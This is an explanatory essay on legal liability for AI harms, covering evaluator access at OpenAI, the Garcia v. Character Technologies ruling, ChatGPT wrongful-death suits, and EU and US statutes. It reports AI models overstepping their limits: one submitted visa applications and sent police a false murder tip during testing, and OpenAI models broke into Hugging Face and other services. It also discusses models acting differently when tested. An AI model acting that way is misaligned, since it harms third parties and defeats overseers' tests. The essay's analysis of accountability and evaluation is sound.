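Two incidents involving Anthropic models, rather than Hugging Face, were the immediate cause of the White House's response. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing, and an Anthropic model had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. Neither incident did much damage. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, called the response the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI companies. Some politicians and commentators want to go further and make the companies strictly liable for such harm.

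The task force did not specify a penalty for staying silent. The word "immediately" is also a weakness in the order. Anthropic reported the visa applications months after they happened, apparently because it had only just found them in its records. A company that rarely searches its records will have less to disclose, so the order also needs to require companies to search them.

Four days before the statement, Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The order changes what companies are supposed to do, but the government still has few ways to learn of an incident that a company conceals. It would probably need to hear from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of that law, but it does not mention a White House order.

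### When an evaluator finds no problem

Outside evaluators could also discover what a company has not disclosed, if they have enough access. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The dismissed employees had feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR and give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not stop working with METR, but critics think the second fear has partly come true.

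Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a private concern is unlikely to get in touch. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

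Suppose one of these groups tests a model and finds no problem, but the model later harms someone. The evaluator did not build the model and could not stop its release, and OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to its own. Blame usually depends on control and causation. The evaluator had little control, and it helped cause the harm only if somebody relied on its result.

How much anyone should rely on an outside evaluator's finding of no problems depends on the evaluator's access. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 tasks, and the tasks are independent, an evaluator who watches 300 has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to 5%. Finding no problem is therefore very weak evidence of safety after 300 tasks but fairly strong evidence after 3,000. Even 3,000 tasks would prove little if the company had chosen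 them all, or if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

An evaluator is therefore mainly responsible for the claim it makes. OpenAI has advised that a useful report should specify which claim the test was designed to check. The evaluator should also report what it asked to see and was refused by the company. If it does both and tests carefully, it does not share the blame for a fault it could not see. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage in a review dated 9 July. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face that week was an internal prototype, and Sol was running without its usual safeguards, so it would be unfair to hold the incident against Apollo's review.

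An evaluator shares the blame if it lets a company present a narrow test as general approval, or softens a finding to keep its access, because people who trust the report cannot see the access agreement behind it. Sometimes access is too poor for an evaluator to honestly reach any conclusion. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month study of whether models might act against users and whether safeguards would catch them. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. By disclosing the limits before the study ended, Apollo made it harder for anyone to mistake an inconclusive report for good news.

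## How courts divide liability between model makers and product companies

If a company ignores a warning from its safety staff, an injured person's lawyer may later read that warning to a jury. The lawyer will usually claim negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, or product liability, or both. Product liability requires proof that the company's product was defective because of a fault in one particular item, an unsafe design or a missing warning. Many American states make this liability strict, so being careful is no defence. Courts have applied these rules to cars and water heaters for decades, but with a chatbot they must first decide whether it is a product. If one company made the model and another made the app, courts must also decide which company is liable for the defect.

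### When the maker of a part is liable

American law already has a rule for products built by several companies, called the component-part doctrine. A company that supplies a sound part is usually not liable when someone else builds a dangerous product with it. A valve maker, for example, cannot inspect every boiler its customers design, and the boiler maker knows better how much pressure the valve must withstand. The supplier loses this protection in two situations.

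One way the maker of a part can be liable is if the part itself is defective. The injured person must show that the defect caused the harm. If a valve cracks at a pressure its maker promised it would withstand, the maker can be liable even if it knew nothing about the boiler the valve was used in.

A supplier can also be liable for a sound component if it takes a substantial role in integrating that component into the product's design. The injured person must then also show that the integration made the product defective and that this defect caused the harm. For example, a valve maker can be liable if its engineers help design a boiler and put a good valve in the wrong place.

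In the pharmacy case, the woman could argue that the laboratory's model was defective because training had removed its warnings about medicines. The laboratory would reply that a model that gives brief answers suits many products and that it had advised against unsupervised medical use. To show that the laboratory helped integrate the model, she would need evidence that the laboratory worked on the pharmacy's chatbot, perhaps by writing the system prompt with the pharmacy's staff. If the laboratory only sold API access, that argument would probably fail. The doctrine therefore gives model makers a reason to stay out of their customers' designs, even when their engineers are most likely to notice a danger in them.

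### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A Florida court applied the doctrine to a language model in 2025. Most of what is known about the case's background comes from the complaint, which the judge summarised in an order attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025).

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google encouraged them to stay, but they left that November and founded Character Technologies. About a year later they launched Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. In 2023 the company began running its model on Google's cloud computing service. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google got a licence to the model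 and rehired both founders. Shazeer now helps lead work on Gemini.

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a queen from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. His therapist did not know about the app and thought social media was the problem. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

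All the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. To rule on such a request, an American judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would support a claim. Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 therefore decided only which claims could proceed. She did not find that the app was defective, that Google had helped build it or that anyone had caused Sewell's death.

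Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, not a product. American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, so a person who blames a book or the story in a video game for an injury usually cannot bring a product liability claim. Garcia complained about what the chatbots said, including sexual conversations with her son, but also that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human habits such as stammering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects like these and not from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver said the Lyft app had distracted the driver, and the court held that the app was a product.

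That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because much of its design is training it to produce certain words. The pharmacy's customer was hurt by a false sentence, which looks a lot like information. Her lawyer might do better to argue that the chatbot was badly designed because it did not pass questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist.

The defendants also argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case, because users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", and she was not yet prepared to hold that they were. Another court, or Conway later in the case, could have reached the opposite conclusion.

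Google argued that it did not make or distribute Character.AI. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if the founders had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that the model had been "invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Conway held that these allegations could support liability for helping to integrate the model into the app, and that Garcia had identified the model's humanlike manner as the defect.

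This reasoning is weakest on the processors. Renting them out does not show that Google helped design the chatbot, even though a chatbot cannot run without them. Conway herself cited a case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court held that this alone was not substantial participation. Designing seats with a carmaker seems closer to integration than renting processors to a start-up does. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence of what Google's engineers did.

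Conway also allowed a claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. She distinguished Google's cloud service from the social media platforms in a Supreme Court case about terrorist content, because those platforms were open to anyone, while Google had allegedly tailored its service to Character Technologies. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

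The founders objected that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Garcia accepted that this was true under the ordinary rules, but argued that the founders had so completely controlled and so badly misused the company that the court should treat them and the company as one. Her complaint alleged that they set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google and left the company a shell. Conway kept the founders in the case while Garcia looked for evidence, and let them raise the objection again after 90 days. Shazeer did so, and Garcia was still opposing him that September. The ruling did not make either founder personally liable. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies also names both men as defendants, so another court may have to consider the question.

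### A settlement and a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show a good reason to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

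Because of the settlement, no jury divided the blame between Google and Character.AI, as a Miami jury had between Tesla and a driver. Conway's ruling is one trial judge's decision about untested allegations, and other courts don't have to follow it.

On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that mentions both potential liability from lawsuits and the high cost of developing the service. The lawsuits were therefore one cause of the company's failure, but probably not the only one.

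According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the bankrupt company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". The buyer could then run the same chatbots without paying for injuries that happened before the sale. People with earlier claims would have to seek a share of the company's remaining money, including the sale proceeds.

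Character.AI may not have enough money to pay everyone it owes. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, says that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney had bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and certain other assets. Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that only $24.7 million of the larger bid was in cash and that a court still had to consider the sales at a hearing on 7 and 8 December. If Disney pays entirely in cash, the two bids would raise $44.7 million in cash. Lenders with security over the assets, and the lawyers and bankers handling the bankruptcy, normally get paid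 before people with injury claims. At 30 cents on the dollar, for example, a family with a $1 million claim would eventually get $300,000.

A component maker's liability matters most when the product company runs out of money. Selling the company's assets free of claims protects the buyer but not, normally, other defendants, so an injured user could still sue Google. To win, the user would have to prove the kind of facts that Garcia only had to allege to survive a motion to dismiss.

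### The ChatGPT cases

OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT and also sells the product, so it cannot blame a separate model maker. The lawsuits against it are mainly about whether ChatGPT caused the harm and what OpenAI should have done to prevent it.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They said OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also accused the company of cutting short safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son had used, to launch it sooner.

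OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Raine's death. The company said that he had shown signs of risk for years before using ChatGPT, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

His earlier troubles do not settle the question, because a death can have more than one cause and a vulnerable user may be easier to harm. The 100 messages could help either side, as evidence that the safeguards worked as intended or that OpenAI's software repeatedly detected a boy in danger and let the conversation continue.

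Similarly, the claim about hurried testing could show that OpenAI was careless, but the Raines would also have to show that longer testing would probably have prevented the harm. A year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI still had no launch test for sycophancy, so running the same tests for more weeks might not have found the problem.

Raine's case is now one of many. In early 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage cases that raise the same questions, while each family keeps its own claim. By July there were about two dozen cases, some also against Microsoft, and lawyers expected at least 50. The judge was only beginning to plan the litigation, which could last years, as Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft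 chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*.

Some cases are not in that group. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge had declined to halt a suit about a man who killed his mother and himself, although the mother's estate was already suing in state court. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under the Florida rule that Conway applied, however, a company can owe a duty of care if it creates a general, foreseeable risk that it can control, even if it could not foresee one particular person's plan. The woman would still have to prove that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting.

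Eight states also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They say it ignored internal warnings, tested too little between releases, and relied on sycophancy and imitated human emotion to keep people using ChatGPT. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, citing OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. The court could therefore have to decide whether a company is liable for harm from a model it had not released.

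Some critics think strict liability is the wrong response to such harm. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that courts see the injuries but not the people whom AI helps, and may discourage systems that do more good than harm. His argument is a good reason not to make a company pay for every bad outcome that follows a conversation with a chatbot. It is less convincing against Garcia's claims about particular design choices, since a company can check users' ages without withdrawing its chatbots.

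### Companies that answer for their chatbots' words

Courts have found it easier to hold a company responsible when its system gives false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot's words as for the rest of its website. Accepting the argument would have left the passenger with a claim only against the chatbot, which owns nothing and cannot be sued.

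In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. Google had argued that users could check the information and that people generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both defences and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier discusses what would follow "if the German ruling holds", so it may still be overturned.

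The defence that users can check the answers they get is stronger for a search engine than for the pharmacy's chatbot, because a search engine also shows users other websites. But users' ability to check does little to protect a person whom a summary describes falsely, because that person cannot make every reader check. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, for example, is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

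Google could face many such claims even if only a tiny fraction of the mistakes in its search summaries led to lawsuits. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculates that more than five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That figure is too high if some searches produce no summary, and most mistakes harm nobody.

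Section 230, a 1996 law, has often protected American companies from liability for what other people write on their websites. According to *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), chatbot makers probably cannot rely on it, because their own systems produce the words.

Neither the Canadian nor the German case divided liability between a model maker and a product company, because Air Canada was the only defendant in the first and Google made both the model and the search engine in the second. The Canadian decision still helps people like the pharmacy's customer, who could sue the chain without first finding out whose model it used. The chain would then have to recover what it could from the laboratory under their contract. But neither decision binds an American court, and a broken promise about a fare is much easier to prove than the cause of a death.

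### When a warning becomes evidence

Google's caution about LaMDA later helped Garcia's case against the company. Conway cited allegations that internal reports had revealed LaMDA's defects and that several employees had studied its dangers to users. She wrote that these allegations, if true, could show that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

One of the warnings came from Timnit Gebru's disputed paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which says that people tend to find meaning and intention in machine-generated text. Garcia used it to argue that Google's own staff had foreseen what happened to her son. Her argument would have been harder to make if Google had succeeded in removing its employees' names from the paper.

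VandeHei and Allen conclude that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", and expect company lawyers to push for less of it. How much candour hurts a company in court depends on the type of claim. In a strict liability claim over a defective design, the injured person usually does not have to prove that the company knew of the danger. Negligence depends partly on what a careful company would have found out, so a company may be negligent if it never tests its medical chatbot.

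But ignorance can help a company accused of aiding and abetting, because that claim requires actual knowledge, not just carelessness about the facts. It can also help a company avoid punitive damages, which often depend on whether the company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. If the laboratory in the pharmacy case had never tested answers about medicines, the woman could still sue it, but she would be less likely to win punitive damages.

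A company can use its warnings to show that it took a danger seriously only if it also did something about the danger. The safety report in the pharmacy case would be strong evidence against the executives who launched the chatbot with a one-line warning. It would have been their best defence if they had delayed the launch and restored the missing warnings.

Some disclosures also weaken a company's legal defense less than its lawyers may fear. OpenAI revealed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. OpenAI can hardly call such conversations unforeseeable now, but with so many users it could not have credibly done so before. Doctors and regulators also need the number.

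In American federal courts, an injured person generally cannot use a repair that a company made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Legislators could give similar protection to the reports that companies write after an incident and share with outside investigators. Protecting research from before a launch would go too far, because in Garcia's case it would have hidden what Google's employees had written about the danger.

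General warnings are weaker evidence than specific findings. A chief executive's speech about the risk to humanity does not show that anyone foresaw bad advice about ibuprofen. But such speeches are central to a lawsuit that Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The plaintiffs want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The court would not first have to work out each company's share of a past injury. It would have to decide whether the danger of a future disaster makes the companies' present business unlawful, which goes far beyond anything Conway decided.

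### Why academics are rarely defendants

No plaintiff in these lawsuits sued a university researcher for publishing a method, a dataset or a paper. Shazeer and De Freitas are researchers, but Garcia sued them over the company they founded and ran. Shazeer also co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, but Garcia's case against him did not depend on that paper.

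Conway's ruling suggests one legal reason. If the use of technology that Google had made public did not make Google a component supplier, the use of a published paper should not make its authors suppliers. Product liability also fits papers poorly, because courts rarely treat ideas as products and the authors usually sell nothing. A negligence claim would be hard to bring under the Florida rule, which requires a defendant to be in a position to control the risk. The three researchers in the pharmacy case could not control the chatbot and did not know it existed.

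Lawyers also have a practical reason not to sue a few academics, who had no dealings with the injured person and can't afford to pay damages. A lawyer who has to prove each defendant's fault will usually sue the company that dealt with the injured person or one that can afford to pay. The lack of lawsuits against academics is therefore weak evidence of whether they were careless.

The three researchers would lose much of this protection if they started a business that adapted their method for the laboratory's medical customers. Because they would be supplying a part and helping to integrate it, they could expect a court to treat them much as Garcia wanted the court to treat Google. If the laboratory employed them to do the same work, the woman would probably sue the laboratory instead.

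## How statutes separate research from commercial supply

University researchers have stayed out of court partly because lawyers had little to gain from suing them. Legislators have begun to turn that practical protection into law, so they have had to decide when research becomes commercial supply. The EU mainly considers whether someone has supplied a model in the course of business, while California and New York look first at how much computing power was used to train it.

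A law can help someone like the pharmacy's customer by preventing her injury or by giving her someone to sue afterwards. Most of the new laws are designed only to prevent injury.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes safety duties that depend mostly on what an AI system is for. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the combined text.

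Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, even when a company is working on a product. Recital 25, part of the Act's official explanation, bases these exemptions on the freedom of science and the need to support innovation. But Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company testing a medical chatbot on patients cannot rely on that exemption.

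Under the EU AI Act, a model reaches the market when someone first supplies it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even at no charge. If the Act had applied in 2022, Meta would have had trouble exempting Galactica's public demonstration by calling it a research project. The Duke students who published PULSE's code would have had a much better case for exemption. CompVis's case would have been weaker than the students' but stronger than Meta's, because it was a university group but expressly allowed companies to use Stable Diffusion commercially. LAION supplied a dataset, which is neither an AI system nor a model, so the Act would not have made LAION a provider. The duty to check the data falls on whoever uses it to train a high-risk system.

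The Act is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a laboratory that relies on an unreleased model for everyday work arguably has to comply. A test of how well that model can hack looks more like exempt development, yet such a test led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The exemption removes only the Act's own duties, so a company harmed by a test in Europe could still sue for negligence under national law.

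Open-source systems are also exempt, unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's transparency rules or do something the Act prohibits. Since 2 December 2026 the prohibitions have included systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if it intends its system to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without much technical work and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system for that purpose. The maker of a general image generator and the person who requests the image can therefore both break the rule, and neither's breach excuses the other's.

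### When the customer becomes the provider

The Act places most duties on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under their own name. In the pharmacy case, the laboratory is the provider of the model and the pharmacy chain is probably the provider of the chatbot.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of certain medical devices. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one already on the market, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into one. If the laboratory sells a general office assistant and the pharmacy chain turns it into a medical device that advises patients, the provider's duties for that system pass from the laboratory to the chain.

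The Omnibus specifies that the laboratory must still supply technical documentation, describe "known limitations and failure modes" and give the new provider access for testing. It also allows authorities to fine a company that refuses. The safety tester's finding about missing warnings is a known failure mode, so the pharmacy's product manager would be entitled to hear about it. A duty to pass on such knowledge would have helped her most, and this requirement comes close to it.

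But the laboratory can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In a 2023 brief, the AI Now Institute objected to a broader exception of this kind. The final version is less harmful because it does not release the laboratory from its separate duties as a model provider. It still lets the laboratory withhold test results from a customer that ignores the restriction, even though that customer's patients may need the results most.

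Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will give. People who publish free tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The three researchers could therefore publish their fine-tuning code without negotiating a contract with every company that used it.

None of Article 25 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk uses, including hiring, to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated this October, the European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards and had published only one standard by then. The rules won't cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design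 later changes significantly or it is intended for use by a public authority. For example, a company could launch a medical chatbot for private clinics in July 2028 and never have to comply if it made no significant design changes.

According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

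This threshold is easy to apply, but it reflects how much computing a modification uses more than how dangerous the modification is. A company could fine-tune a model to remove its medical warnings with a tiny fraction of the threshold amount, leaving the original laboratory as the model's only provider. The company might still be the provider of a chatbot built on the model, but if it only sold the altered model to others, it could escape a model provider's duties.

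According to the law firm Freshfields, when several organisations develop a model together, the provider is typically the consortium's coordinator but can be the consortium itself. It would have been useful to settle who the provider was before CompVis, Runway and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion.

### What model makers must tell their customers

Article 53 already applies, and its current text (European Commission, *Article 53*) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that intend to build on it "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The provider must also publish a summary of the training content. The laboratory could not satisfy the first duty by advising against unsupervised medical use without explaining why. However, it may protect trade secrets, and it could try to claim that its test results are a trade secret.

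Providers of open models do not have to give their users this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. This exemption is partly reasonable, because anyone can download and test an open model. But the university that trained the model may know what to test for when a small company using it does not.

The open-source exemption is also awkward for academics. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that under the Commission's guidelines an open licence may not restrict commercial use. A university that permits only research therefore cannot use the exemption, and has to rely on its model not being a commercial supply. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges companies for a licence, or if it collects personal data from people who want access, unless this is strictly for security. A university could still ask for a name and a reason,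 as Kilcher could have done, if it used the answers only to keep dangerous people out.

The AI Act does not give the woman in hospital any compensation. Fines the Commission's AI Office collects under the amended Act go to the EU budget.

### Who pays under the new Product Liability Directive

The purpose of the EU's new Product Liability Directive is compensation, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software and AI systems, whether a company sells them on a disc or runs them online.

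An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. A product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act does not compensate injured people, but its safety rules may therefore help them prove a defect.

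Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects.

Suppose a university trains a model to recognise skin cancer and publishes it for free. A start-up builds it into a paid phone app. The app misses a patient's melanoma because the university used too few photographs of dark skin, and the patient is harmed. The patient can sue the start-up, which cannot defend itself by proving that the fault was in the university's model. The university has not placed anything on the market, so the patient cannot sue it under the directive.

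The result changes if the university supplies the same model differently:

| How the model reaches the patient | Whom the patient can sue under the directive |
|---|---|
| The university publishes it for free and the start-up builds it into an app | The start-up |
| The university sells the start-up a licence | The start-up and the university, each for the whole loss |
| A university spin-off sells it to the start-up | The start-up and the spin-off, each for the whole loss |
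| The patient downloads the free model and runs it at home | Nobody |

This distinction is sensible. The start-up chose the model, can test it on the patients it expects, and can include the cost of insurance in the app's price. The university earns nothing from the app and may not know it exists. If the university starts to sell the model, it can insure itself too.

Two groups of patients can still end up without full compensation. A patient who runs the free model at home has only an ordinary negligence claim, and would have to show that the university owed a duty of care and breached it. A patient who is the start-up's customer may win in court, but the start-up may not be able to pay in full. If it has only €50,000, the patient loses €250,000, however rich the university is. The directive allows EU countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases but doesn't require them to.

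If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue its importer or its EU representative, or in some cases the company that handled delivery. A company cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability to the injured person. It can agree not to recover compensation it has paid from a small software supplier, but the injured person can still sue that supplier.

The directive treats software as a product but does not treat information as one, so the pharmacy chain might also argue that its software worked as designed and only the information was bad. The customer could reply, as Garcia did in Florida, that the design was defective. The chain could instead argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it launched the chatbot. The directive generally allows that defence, but the laboratory's safety report would defeat it.

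The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and lost personal data, but not discrimination or damage to someone's reputation. A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to claim for some of those excluded harms. Claimants would still have had to show that a company was negligent, but a court could then have presumed that the negligence caused the AI system's output, if that was reasonably likely. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

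Without it, a job applicant rejected by a biased system still has somebody to sue, but must rely on national law to find out what went wrong inside the system. That may leave many people no better off than if they had no claim.

### California and New York

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. The law makes no exception for research, so a university that trained a model cannot use this defence either.

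But AB 316 doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it or was less at fault than someone else. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that people's legal responsibility for their agents and machines generally depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. If an AI agent does something its developer could not reasonably have expected, the developer may win a negligence case without blaming the agent. AB 316 also doesn't stop the laboratory and the pharmacy from blaming each other.

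California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act separate large developers from everyone else. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Many universities take in that much money, but few if any could afford the computing. The computing threshold therefore exempts academic research, which the law doesn't have to define, and most companies that build on other people's models.

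Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new model. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as a release. The plan must also cover the company's internal use of its models, which makes SB 53 stronger than the EU Act on this point. RAISE, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original 2025 version of RAISE expressly exempted universities doing academic research.

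Among private individuals, only employees who suffer retaliation can sue under SB 53, and RAISE gives injured people no claim. The states can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law makes it harder to bring an ordinary lawsuit, and both could supply useful evidence. For example, if a developer ignores its published plan, an injured person's lawyer can show the plan to a jury.

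### Claims against makers and users

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises. It would treat AI systems as products, so Garcia would not have had to argue about whether a chatbot was one. A company that deployed a system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

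The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. That matters to a pharmacy chain whose contract caps the laboratory's liability at $40,000. It would help the injured woman indirectly, because the chain is less likely to run out of money if it can recover some from the laboratory. But if the chain had made only minor changes, the rules for deployers might leave her having to prove her federal claim against a laboratory she had never dealt with.

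On 30 September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models, covering both makers and users, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Including users is useful when someone deliberately uses a model to harm a victim and the maker has taken proper precautions. It would not make any additional party liable in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI both made and ran the models. Criminal penalties may deter companies, but a prison sentence does not compensate the victim.

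### Strict liability and its costs

The break-in also renewed interest in strict liability. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a rule for activities that stay dangerous however carefully they are done, such as transporting radioactive material. By late July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into several other public services. The stolen data were reportedly fairly harmless, mainly answers to a hacking test, but Porcaro points out that the next target could be more sensitive.

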